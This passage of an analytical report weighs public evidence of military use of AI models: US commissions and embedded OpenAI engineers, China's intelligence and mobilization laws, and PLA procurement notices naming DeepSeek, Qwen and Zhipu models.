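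Outsiders can't check how well these rules work, because the disclosures are confidential and the Army hasn't published who did what. The hardest cases involve advice, because an officer who persuades the Army that it needs more autonomous systems could increase demand for a whole industry's products without seeing a bid. The concern was practical, since Meta had announced its military headset partnership with Anduril the month before Bosworth joined.

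The unit is weaker evidence about OpenAI than it first appeared, because a commission ties the Army to a person, who can change employers. By June 2026 the Army listed both Weil and McGrew as former OpenAI staff. Of the three officers it added that month, one came from Cloudflare, one came from the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and the third, Serkan Piantino, had worked at Facebook and Reddit. None of the seven officers had a listed post at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI by then.

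The commissions are also weak evidence of state control. A reserve officer on duty has to follow orders, but the officer's company doesn't. The executives were advising the Army, so the influence probably ran mostly from them to the Army.

### Engineers at military commands

OpenAI's contract amendment of February 27, 2026 is more informative about the use of its models because it lets the company place its own engineers with the military to help staff install and use its AI. The Intercept quotes a clause under which these engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings". The clause lists combatant commands and service and theater components.

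The clause is good evidence that both sides expected people close to military operations to use OpenAI's models. A company selling only office software would be less likely to need it. But "can be deployed" only permits deployment and doesn't show that any engineer has been deployed. An engineer at Central Command might also do work unrelated to operations, such as fixing logins for the personnel office. To place the work on the scale, an analyst would need to know which tool the engineer maintains and who uses its output.

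OpenAI described the arrangement somewhat differently the day after signing. It promised cleared engineers "helping the government" and cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The engineers make the model more useful to the military, while the researchers are supposed to help keep its use within the agreed limits. Counting both groups together would overstate the help the military was getting.

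In *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov*, OpenAI advertises for engineers to embed with its most important government customers. Simplify's repost, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, lists an active TS/SCI clearance (Top Secret, with access to sensitive intelligence) and travel of up to 50%. The requirement for an active clearance suggests that OpenAI had work waiting and didn't want to spend eight months on vetting. But the advertisement also covers civilian agencies, so it doesn't confirm that the engineers would work at a military command.

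### Researchers who leave to build models for the state

None of these moves shows that the state is directing what a developer builds, which is level 4 on the scale. Better evidence would be researchers leaving a developer's training team for a government program that trains its own models. They would bring knowledge that is hard to buy, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a very large training run stable.

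A single researcher who leaves a lab for a government program could have a personal reason, such as wanting to live near family. If six members of the same training team joined the same program within a few months, the most likely explanation would be that the state had decided to build something. If the developer kept paying their salaries, that would also suggest the company was cooperating.

The researcher's new job matters as much as the new employer. Governments also hire AI researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, and that work can require a clearance. OpenAI has a vacancy in its policy team for a *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, a role it links to recent government actions. Someone could move from that job to a federal testing office without helping to build a military model.

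### Counting the flow

Clearance rules bar a company from using its facility clearance in advertising but allow it to advertise jobs that require a personal clearance. A developer's job advertisements are therefore especially useful, because they can reveal classified work that its marketing has to leave out.

Six vacancies at OpenAI and Anthropic show how to sort them.

| Vacancy | Kind of work | What it suggests |
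| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, forward deployed engineer | Customer engineering, active clearance required | Classified work under way or expected soon |
| Anthropic, a technical role listed on the hiring platform Greenhouse | Customer engineering, active clearance required | The same |
| Anthropic, a government sales role | Technical sales, clearance "strongly preferred" | An effort to win or expand government business |
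| OpenAI's *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)* | Security administration | Highly restricted programs that the company runs or is preparing for |
| OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* | Security administration | Enough cleared staff to need someone to manage their access |
| OpenAI, cyber evaluation lead | Policy | Work with the government on testing |

Three of the six jobs involve customers, two involve security, one involves policy, and none involves training models. This fits developers that sell existing models to the government better than developers that build new ones to its orders. The evidence is weak, because a search for government-related jobs would tend to miss a vacancy on a training team. The date of each advertisement also matters, since an Anthropic vacancy means something different if it was posted before the Pentagon excluded the company.

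A proper count would cover every vacancy at the company on one day, exclude duplicates, and give the share that require a clearance. OpenAI's advertisement for a forward deployed engineer names three cities and also appears on the job site Simplify, so a program that doesn't remove duplicates could count it four times.

The share then needs to be compared with that of another company, such as a cloud company or a defense-software firm, at a similar time relative to its first classified contract. Archived careers pages can supply the older figures. The numbers here are invented.

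| Company (illustrative) | Vacancies | Requiring a clearance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI developer today | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Cloud company, two years after its first classified contract | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| Defense-software firm at the same stage | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The shares suggest that the AI developer resembles the cloud company, a commercial business with a government branch, although in raw numbers the cloud company looks by far the most military of the three. A rise in the developer's share toward 30% over two years would be a much stronger sign of military use than any single advertisement.

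The same method works for existing staff. Simplify lists OpenAI's workforce as between 5,001 and 10,000, so fifty cleared engineers would be at most 1% of it. Professional profiles can show how many people arrived from the military and defense contractors in a year and how many left for them. Dividing the first figure by all arrivals and the second by all departures avoids mistaking company growth for greater interest in defense, because a company that doubles in size will hire more veterans even if that interest hasn't changed. Profiles are less reliable for the most secret jobs, which people often describe vaguely or leave out.

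### Letters and resignations

Staff protests are evidence of military use, though they are usually read as a sign against it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing its work on Project Maven, and some resigned. The letter was good evidence that Google was doing military work at the time. It became evidence against future work only when Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Even then, a company may be giving up only one project. In 2026, Google left the drone swarm contest but still signed a classified agreement.

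Employees' public protest letters are usually better evidence of what a company has agreed to than of what the military does with its models. Employees without a clearance may be well informed about company policy but have probably never seen the model at work on a classified network. Cleared engineers may have seen it, but they have signed non-disclosure agreements.

As with vacancies, the share of staff who sign matters more than the number of signatures. Three hundred signatures would be 6% of a company with 5,000 employees but only 0.2% of one with 150,000. Signatures from the people who train the models should count for more, because a developer can't easily replace them. A later letter may have fewer names because the strongest objectors have already left, so a drop isn't proof that staff have changed their minds.

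## China's powers over its AI companies

The Trump administration pressured Anthropic by using laws about supply chain sabotage and threatening to use a defense production law. The Chinese government has broader powers over its developers. Its laws place duties on every organization in the country, the Communist Party has branches inside companies, and state bodies hold small stakes that come with board seats. Regulators also decide which chatbots the public may use, and officials can restrict where a developer's staff travel. It is much less clear how often anyone has used these powers to get a frontier model for the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

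### Military-civil fusion after the name disappeared

Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. Two years later the Communist Party set up a central commission, led by Xi, to run it, and similar commissions followed in the provinces. Officials later stopped using the phrase. According to *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, an article in The Diplomat, Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019, and it does not appear in the national five-year plans of 2021 and March 2026.

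The article argues that Beijing hid the policy because the United States had begun to penalize companies and researchers for taking part in it. The best evidence is that the institutions still exist. The Party's charter still lists fusion among its strategies, and Shandong province's commission was still operating in 2025. A laboratory in Qingdao that works on anti-submarine technology dropped the phrase from its name but continued the same kind of work. None of these examples involves a frontier developer, so they are evidence that the policy survived but not that it reaches DeepSeek. CSET considers the reasons for the phrase's decline unclear, though it thinks Beijing's goals for the defense sector have stayed the same.

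Military-civil fusion also has a successor, called national strategic integration. Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration*, describes it as an effort to pool the country's strategic resources across jurisdictions, and says that its structure is opaque and that outsiders know little about its final aims. *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, calls it broader and bolder than fusion and reports that the old fusion commission is responsible for its overall design. An analyst who searches Chinese documents only for "military-civil fusion" would therefore miss the new policy and see only the old one's decline.

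### What the laws require

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017), the law American officials cite most often, obliges any organization or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. The agencies the law empowers include military intelligence, according to a summary by China Justice Observer, so a PLA intelligence unit could use it to ask a developer for help. But an order for targeting software or a better drone would be hard to describe as intelligence work. Article 7 also requires organizations to keep secret what they learn about state intelligence work. A developer that complied could not announce it, so a lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

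The National People's Congress' *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015) is broader because it requires organizations to give necessary support to the relevant military bodies as well as the security agencies. It doesn't specify what that support includes.

The defense mobilization law is more specific. Legislators adopted a revised version on August 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the law defines mobilization as the measures the state takes, in response to threats, to move quickly between peacetime and wartime and to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities". Threats to China's "development interests" count, and that term could cover a great deal. ISW (2026), an American research group, thinks the revision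 would probably let the state requisition civilian assets for military purposes in situations short of war.

Organizations have lighter duties before mobilization than after it. Article 9 of the April draft, *National Defense Mobilization Law Draft Revision* (2026), requires them to prepare in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state orders mobilization. Hoffman, a specialist on Chinese mobilization, notes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that the draft also extended the rules on stockpiling and priority supply to data and software. A model's weights would plausibly count as either.

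Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) summarizes the law's final text. Article 7 sets up a system for collecting data relevant to mobilization, and Article 60 requires sectors including telecommunications, cybersecurity and energy to provide defense services. Once the state declares mobilization, it can requisition civilian facilities and equipment. The revision also adds the word "expropriation", which the Taiwanese analyst Yang Tai-yuan considers more forcible than requisition because it implies confiscation, according to Focus Taiwan's *China defense mobilization law signals preparations for full-scale conflict*.

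Datenna concludes that no meaningful legal barrier remains between a Chinese company's data and the military. That may be true in wartime, but Datenna sells tools for tracing companies' defense links, so it has a reason to stress the law's reach. The sectors it lists from Article 60 do not include AI development, and the new technology clause that China Daily quotes refers to "advanced technologies" and "emerging fields" without naming AI. Alibaba's cloud business might come under telecommunications or cybersecurity, but a small model developer might not fall under any listed sector. The revision also requires special mobilization measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely, but a company would have trouble enforcing that limit because Chinese courts answer to the Party.

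There is almost no record of the state using the revised law against a developer, because the law is very new and China does not appear to have declared a national mobilization. These laws let the state compel developers, but a developer they cover may still be an ordinary supplier in practice.

### Party branches, special shares and state money

China's Company Law requires companies to let the Party set up organizations inside them, and Party rules call for one wherever at least three Party members work. In a private company, the organization's formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, rather than to run the business. Any large Chinese company, in any industry, is likely to have one, so its presence is almost no evidence of military use. A Party secretary who also ran the office that dealt with defense customers would be a stronger sign.

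State bodies also buy "special management shares", which are usually about 1% of a subsidiary and carry rights that an ordinary 1% holder wouldn't have. In 2021 state-backed investors took such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. ByteDance has linked the stake to Chinese licensing rules for its news and video apps. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that a fund tied to the internet regulator had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Both cases are consistent with a government that wants to control what people read and watch. Board seats could give officials an early view of company plans, including those for AI, but neither stake is good evidence of a link to the PLA.

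In March 2025, funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu. Chinese cities compete for technology companies because they want the jobs and prestige, so this state investment is weak evidence that the central government was directing Zhipu's research.

The connection can be much closer in other industries. CSET describes Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute. The governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it, and it later sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. This was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system. But the founder's background and the product were better clues than the government investment, since provincial governments invest in many companies that never sell to the military.

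Some of this money is hard to find. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies had begun to obscure the name of an important state fund that invests in technology with both civilian and military uses. Every Chinese company has a registration number that stays the same even when others describe the company vaguely, so searching by number is more reliable than searching by name. The concealment suggests that these companies thought an open link to the military would hurt them.

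### Model registration and computing power

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with regulators before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Regulators can delay a product if the company displeases them, which gives the state influence over every developer with a consumer business. In documented cases, regulators have mostly used the rules for political censorship. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a version built for the PLA would not need to appear in the register, and analysts cannot treat its absence as evidence that it does not exist.

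Control over chips could influence what a developer builds more, since American export rules keep the most advanced chips scarce in China. Wang and Xing (2025), in *网络安全法完成修改*, report that the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and expanding computing infrastructure. That commitment does not specify which developers get priority. If officials gave a developer scarce chips on the condition that it train a model for the PLA, that would be direct evidence of military priorities (level 4). General computing subsidies, which many local governments offer, are not direct evidence of such priorities.

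### What is known about five developers

| Developer | Ownership | Known state money or stakes | Military work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Grew out of Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early work | None known when it became famous in January 2025 | PLA requests for systems based on its models; a US official alleges direct help |
| Alibaba | Shareholders in New York and Hong Kong | 1% of a media subsidiary | The Pentagon alleges military ties but has named no project in its notice |
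| Zhipu | Shareholders in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Several city-backed funds | The US Commerce Department alleges help with military modernization |
| Moonshot | Private, with Alibaba as a major investor | Little documented | Little documented |
| ByteDance | Private, with founders, staff and mostly foreign investment firms as owners | 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary | Little documented |

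The developers would rank differently depending on which column an analyst relied on. Zhipu has the most visible state funding, but DeepSeek, which had no known state funding in early 2025, has the clearest record of PLA interest. The PLA is probably interested more because DeepSeek's models are good and free than because of any tie between the company and the state.

CSET's analysis could have missed a single PLA AI contract won by one of the five, because it looked closely only at organizations that had won at least two of the published contracts. The PLA also keeps some purchases secret. iFlytek Digital, a speech and data firm that isn't among the five, was the only company without declared state ownership to win 20 or more of the published contracts.

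All five have released open-weight models, which the PLA can use without getting help from the developers or putting pressure on them. The state's powers matter most for what the PLA can't download, such as closed models, custom training, engineers' time and computing power. ByteDance is useful to watch because it has generally kept its best Doubao models closed, so if one appeared in a PLA system, somebody at the company would probably have had to cooperate.

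### The American accusations

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" (Taipei Times, 2025). NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* reports that, in the same interview, the official also alleged that DeepSeek shared user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and used shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted American chips.

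The official's most concrete evidence was that PLA procurement records refer to DeepSeek more than 150 times (TVB News' *US official* (2025)). Reuters could not verify the count, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions about privacy. The count is also consistent with an innocent explanation, since DeepSeek's models were free and well known in early 2025 and many PLA offices would have named them in software requests even if the company had no contact with the military. To support the claim about going beyond open-source access, the official would have needed evidence such as an invoice, a support contract or a model that DeepSeek had never released.

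If the official was right to say "willingly", the episode is evidence of military use but not of compulsion. The shell companies, if they existed, also don't fit well with tight state control, because a developer at the center of a state program would have less reason to seek its own chips abroad. It might still have had to if the state had too few to give.

The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American technology to the companies on it. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, alleging that it had advanced China's military modernization through AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The published notice didn't describe a project, so outsiders can't check the allegation. iFlytek, the company from which iFlytek Digital emerged, has been on the list since 2019.

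The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of a 2021 defense law. On June 8, 2026, it added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Officials had posted a version with the same companies in February but withdrew it minutes later without explanation (Fortune (2026)). Tencent, on the list since 2025, is trying to get off it (Fortune (2026)). China and several of the companies rejected the June allegations, according to The Online Citizen's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to Chinese military firms list* (2026).

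The legal definition of a "Chinese military company" covers much more than weapons makers. A company can qualify because it holds a license for military production, which would be strong evidence of military work. It can also qualify through research partnerships with China's industry ministry or by having premises in a military-civil fusion zone, and a civilian company might do either for grants or cheap rent. The notice quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Expands Chinese Military Company List* (2026) records only that the deputy secretary determined that the companies qualify. It doesn't specify which part of the definition Alibaba met, so the listing is only modest evidence that Alibaba works with the PLA.

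FDD's *Updated Pentagon List Targets China's Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, a supporter of the list who chairs the House committee on China, called the June designations "a warning to American businesses". NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* connects the designations to growing concern about China's use of non-state businesses for military purposes. A warning can be reasonable on weaker evidence than a factual claim needs, because an investor may prefer to avoid a company with even a moderate chance of military ties. But an analyst who wants to know whether Alibaba's models are in PLA systems needs the facts behind the warning.

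### Whether the law makes every company available to the army

In a 2020 speech, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Silicon Valley that Chinese companies must share technology with the military "under penalty of law". Vice President Mike Pence had made a similar claim the year before. On this view, contracts and state shareholdings hardly matter, because the army can take what it needs from companies without them. In a more careful version of the argument, Hoffman writes that a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 exists within a legal system that treats it as "a mobilizable asset", whatever its origins, and that companies must always be ready for mobilization.

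In testimony to a congressional commission, Kania (2023) accepted that the Chinese state could force companies to hand over technology but thought this unlikely to work on a large scale. She noted that policy had relied mainly on incentives and reform, with uneven results, and expected only a limited share of technology companies to work actively with the PLA in the near term.

The defense industry is one obstacle. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Jinping Has Further Boosted the Military-Industrial Group of China* describes research confined to particular defense companies and institutes. It cites a 2017 complaint from a Chinese center for promoting military-civil fusion about monopolies, difficult entry and information kept in separate channels. Secrecy rules are another obstacle, because a company normally needs a military secrecy qualification before it can do classified weapons work. Companies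 also have foreign business to protect. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's list at first mainly hurt companies' reputations but now brings contract bans, including one on American companies that hire lobbyists who also work for listed firms.

CSET's contract data partly supports both sides. State-owned companies and research institutes with defense ties were eleven of the PLA's top fifteen AI suppliers. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations with at least two awards were companies that declared no state ownership, which is hard to reconcile with a closed industry. Many of these companies are small and obscure. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) opens with a 266-person company from China's coal belt that the PLA had banned from bidding for a year for falsifying documents. CSET could not tell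 whether fusion policy had caused the change, and these companies may simply have seen a growing market.

The two views are partly about different situations. Pompeo's claim was about peacetime, and the laws don't support it as he stated it, since none of the provisions above plainly orders a company to hand over its technology then. Kania's account fits the public record of those years better. Hoffman's argument would be much stronger in a war over Taiwan, because the legal duties would be in force and a company would have less foreign business left to protect. Even then, requisitioning a data center wouldn't guarantee that its engineers could adapt a model to a targeting system in a week. Hoffman herself leaves open whether China could sustain mobilization in a high-technology war without causing economic and social problems.

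The sanctions argument may also weaken over time. A company that avoids the PLA to stay off the American list loses that reason once it is listed anyway. Alibaba's New York shares fell only about 1% on the day of the June announcement, and Baidu's about 2%. Both companies still have foreign customers and chip supplies to lose, though, so they still have reasons to be cautious.

### Observations that would separate the two views

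| Observation | What it would support | How it could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A frontier developer gets a military secrecy qualification | The barriers between developers and the PLA are falling | A subsidiary may hold it for office software |
| A developer signs a contract directly with the PLA | The same, but also that the army buys what it wants instead of commanding it | The contract may cover cloud storage |
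| A developer joins a mobilization exercise | The legal duties are working in practice | Officials may only be surveying what equipment it has |
| The PLA gets a closed model without any contract or payment | The army can take what it needs | A contract may exist but be secret |
| A developer refuses the PLA and suffers no penalty | Companies have real room to say no | The army may have had another supplier |

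The secrecy qualification is probably the most practical of these to look for, because companies sometimes mention it in stock exchange filings or on their websites. Like an American facility clearance, it allows a company to do classified work but doesn't prove that it is doing any. For a frontier developer, it would still be more informative than a Party branch or a city's investment, because the company would have had to apply for it and accept the risk of sanctions.

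Its absence would be weaker evidence against the first view, that formal ties don't matter. This makes the view hard to test with the usual public records. People who hold it can make it testable by naming in advance a case that would change their minds, such as a developer that openly refused a PLA request and then kept its licenses, chips and management.

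## Reading Chinese military procurement and research

Chinese law sets out what the state could demand from an AI developer. Outsiders learn what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys and tests mostly from its procurement notices and from papers by its universities. Both can be very specific. A notice may name the model, the task and the deadline, details that the Pentagon rarely publishes together. But few notices show whether the PLA got a working system, and even fewer show whether the model's developer helped.

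### What a notice contains

The PLA publishes procurement notices on its own websites, chiefly the Military Procurement Network (军队采购网) and a separate site for weapons and equipment. According to Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, one PLA platform carries about 25,000 notices a day, so most of the work is finding the few relevant ones. A notice's Chinese title usually identifies the stage the purchase has reached.

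| Title | Translation | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 采购意向公开 | Disclosure of procurement intent | A unit plans to buy something |
| 采购公告 or 公开招标 | Procurement announcement or open tender | A unit asks for bids |
| 询价 | Request for quotations | A unit asks for prices |
| 单一来源采购公告 | Sole-source announcement | A unit names one supplier without a competition |
| 中标公示 | Winning-bid announcement | A supplier has won |

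Requests are a better source than awards on what a system should do, because they can include technical requirements and a delivery date, but awards are better for identifying the supplier. All the award notices that CSET studied name the product and the winner, about three-quarters give the price, and the winning-bid announcements among them list up to three bidders.

Buyers often leave out sensitive details by writing 某, which means "a certain". One award in CSET's data is for a "Ground Control Simulation System for a Certain Type of UAV", which shows that the PLA wanted a drone simulator but not which drone it was for. Prices are missing more often from awards to universities and research institutes (36%) than from awards to companies (just over 20%).

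### Searching in Chinese

A search can start with the names of models and developers, such as DeepSeek (深度求索), Qwen (通义千问) and Zhipu (智谱). Many notices describe a function without naming a model, so the search also needs general terms such as 大模型 (large model), 辅助决策 (decision support) and 智能问答 (intelligent question answering). A search for only 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) could miss a notice that uses 大模型 instead.

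Translation can make a notice look more warlike than it is. The phrase 目标检测 can mean "target detection" or "object detection", a task that parking-lot cameras also perform. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) raise this problem in *China's Military AI Wish List* with some of the PLA's requests about objects in space. Readers have to work out the meaning from the surrounding text, such as a mention of a weapon.

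CSET's researchers used a more elaborate method for their 2025 study. They collected every award notice that contained any term from a long list of Chinese terms, then sorted the notices both by the words in the project title and with an OpenAI model that applied the study's definition of AI. A person decided when the two methods disagreed. The search list includes only one commercial language model, Huawei's PanGu, so the search would have missed a notice that mentioned DeepSeek and no other listed term. This probably had little effect on the results, because the data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became famous.

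The study's definition of AI matters more because it covers drones, virtual reality, data collection and specialized chips as well as language models. The totals therefore can't show how much frontier AI the PLA buys.

### Finding the supplier's owners

Chinese suppliers often bid through subsidiaries. An analyst should look up the winner's full Chinese name in a business registry, note its registration number, and trace its shareholders up to a person, a fund or a state body. Company websites can also help, because a firm may advertise a parent that is hard to find in the registry. CSET used both sources and credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which reduced the number of organizations with at least two awards from 439 to 338.

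iFlytek Digital is a difficult case. It was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly gave up its shares. But the people who ultimately benefited from the new ownership were iFlytek executives. A search for iFlytek's own contracts would miss the 20 that iFlytek Digital won, although the two companies evidently remain close.

CSET counts iFlytek Digital among the companies without state ownership because the company doesn't declare any. Relying on such declarations probably makes the PLA's suppliers look more private than they are, and CSET acknowledges that many of the companies it counts this way almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

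### What the large datasets contain

CSET's 2025 study covers 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Among the 338 organizations with at least two awards, companies that declared no state ownership won 764 contracts, a little under half of the group's total. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies, and made up 26% of the total value of the group's priced contracts. It is therefore defensible to say either that private firms lead or that state firms lead, depending on whether one counts contracts or money.

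The priced notices total $535.5 million, far less than 1% of Chinese military spending over the two years. The number of notices rose by about 20% from the last eight months of 2023 to the same months of 2024, which may mean that the PLA bought more AI or that it published more of its purchases.

In the successor study, Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They found requests for AI to help find, identify and track targets on land, at sea and in space. Such AI would belong at level 2 if the PLA fielded it. They also found requests for systems that generate deepfakes and for software that predicts political unrest. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so they think many of these projects were trials. None of the requests was for a major weapon system.

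The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is not a reliable success rate, because a single project can produce a disclosure of intent and then a tender, and some award notices from early 2023 are missing. The study also doesn't count requests by task or technique, so it can't show what share of them concern targeting.

Three counts of DeepSeek's appearances in procurement records seem to conflict. The US official who accused DeepSeek in June 2025 cited more than 150 references. That October, the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of notices from the previous six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025), a Reuters review of patents, tenders and papers, found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and only one naming Qwen, according to the Taipei Times reprint.

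All three could be right, because one notice can mention DeepSeek many times and each group may have seen different notices. But they aren't three independent findings. According to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, Reuters used tenders collected by Jamestown and couldn't verify all of them.

The twelve-to-one ratio may also exaggerate DeepSeek's lead over Qwen. In January 2025 DeepSeek released, under its own name, several smaller models it had made by retraining Qwen and Llama. A PLA office that asked for DeepSeek could have ended up running a modified Qwen.

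The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) states its conclusions with different levels of confidence. It finds that the PLA has shown clear interest in generative AI for intelligence work and has designed systems for that purpose, but says only that the PLA has "likely procured" such AI. It also judges that the PLA and China's defense industry have very likely adapted both foreign and Chinese models. These distinctions are sensible because an office can be interested in a tool, or even design one, without buying it.

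### From a request to a working system

A procurement request shows that a unit wanted something and had got as far as asking for it. In November 2024 the PLA asked for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone delivered them. State media have published images of armed robot dogs in Chinese drills, but those images show a different, simpler product and don't show that the dogs could scout together on their own.

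An award is stronger evidence because a named company has agreed to build the system, usually for a known price. The company may still fail or deliver something the unit never uses.

The best evidence that a system is in use is usually a later contract to maintain (维护) or upgrade (升级) it. A unit has little reason to pay to maintain software it never installed. Reports from users also help. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in May 2025 a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute in Shenyang said his team was using DeepSeek. He praised it as a source of new research methods, so this is real use, but more for engineering research than for combat.

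Military use of hardware is easier to confirm than military use of a language model on a closed Chinese network, which outsiders can't see. CSET can report that the PLA Rocket Force has flown Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan, because other countries can see a drone near their airspace.

Public records of a project may even stop because it went well. According to CSET, a supplier that completes a public contract can gain access to later contracts that the PLA awards by invitation or without competition. A prototype with no visible follow-up may therefore have failed or moved to a contract that outsiders can't find.

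### One notice from text to conclusion

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province published a notice for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that the system had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models" and its functions included "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The notice is a request, so it is evidence of what the unit wanted in March 2025, before any supplier had delivered anything.

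The product is a cyber range, a practice network on which staff rehearse attack and defense. "Intelligent attack" most naturally means software that assists or plays the intruder in an exercise. Training for cyber operations counts as support (level 1). The same software might work against a real network, but that isn't a requirement in the quoted text.

The unit asked for a connection to "DeepSeek and other large models." It apparently wanted to be able to change models, so it didn't depend on DeepSeek in particular.

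The buyer had not yet chosen a supplier when it published the notice, so the next step is to search for a winning-bid announcement with the same project name or number. If the winner was a local software company, its engineers could have downloaded DeepSeek's model and connected it without contacting DeepSeek.

The analyst should also check for duplicates. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a report by two US House committees that cites a July 10 notice. That notice also specifies DeepSeek for a military cyber range and uses the same two phrases about attack and penetration. It could be a later stage of the Anhui project, a second attempt after the first tender failed, or a request from another unit that copied the wording. Copying is plausible because Probasco and colleagues found strikingly similar requirements in the PLA's requests for base security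 systems. Until project numbers show whether the two notices belong to separate projects, it is safer to count them as one.

There is strong evidence that a PLA unit wanted a training range that could use DeepSeek. There is weak evidence that it got one, and the House committees did not identify any live operation in which the military used the model. There is almost no evidence that DeepSeek helped, because the notice would probably read the same whether or not the model had helped (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

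### What open weights do to the evidence

Outsiders could infer that Anthropic had agreed to Claude's use in a Palantir system, because the company controlled access to the model. The same inference fails for most Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' weights and that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen alone. If a PLA institute runs Qwen, this shows that the institute wants the tool, but not that Alibaba helped or even knows.

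A model's name in a procurement request is weak evidence that its developer cooperated with the military. Emerging Technology Observatory describes a May 2025 request from a PLA laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which US rules bar from sale to China, for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably one of the models that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama. If so, the laboratory planned to use the work of DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and Nvidia, and didn't need any of them to agree.

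The purchasing rules can also keep a developer from selling directly to the military. Probasco and colleagues found that many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, was too new to qualify when most of these requests appeared, but an older contractor could have bid and then installed DeepSeek's model.

Even closed models give their developers limited protection against military use. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents from July 2026. Many of them describe distillation, in which researchers train a smaller model on a stronger one's answers. Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which does intelligence and cyber work, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. To get a model that could run entirely inside military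 networks, they had GPT-3.5 summarize software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The resulting model was trained for military work (level 3), but OpenAI's only known part was having a product the researchers could access.

### What help from a developer would look like

Evidence of help has to be something that a download can't explain.

| Sign | Why a download doesn't explain it | Other explanations |
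| --- | --- | --- |
| The PLA has a version that the developer never released | The developer controls the unreleased weights | A contractor retrained the public version, or somebody leaked the model |
| The developer wins a contract for custom training | Its staff would do the work | The contract may be for office software |
| The developer has a support contract | Its engineers would fix problems for the user | A reseller may be using the developer's name |
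| The developer's staff write a paper with military researchers | The authors presumably worked together | One author may have changed jobs before publication |
| Military staff visit the developer repeatedly | Nobody needs a meeting to download a file | The visits may be about sales, recruitment or regulation |

The last row describes a real allegation. According to IANS, the House committees reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, but they did not say what the visitors discussed. The visits are better evidence of contact than any number of tenders naming Zhipu's models, and "moderate confidence" that a channel exists seems about right. They are much weaker evidence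 that Zhipu built anything for the unit.

The committees also cite an October 2024 notice requesting Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. At the time, Zhipu let anyone download some GLM models but kept its strongest ones closed, so the request would have required the company's cooperation only if it was for a closed version.

### Papers that describe more than they prove

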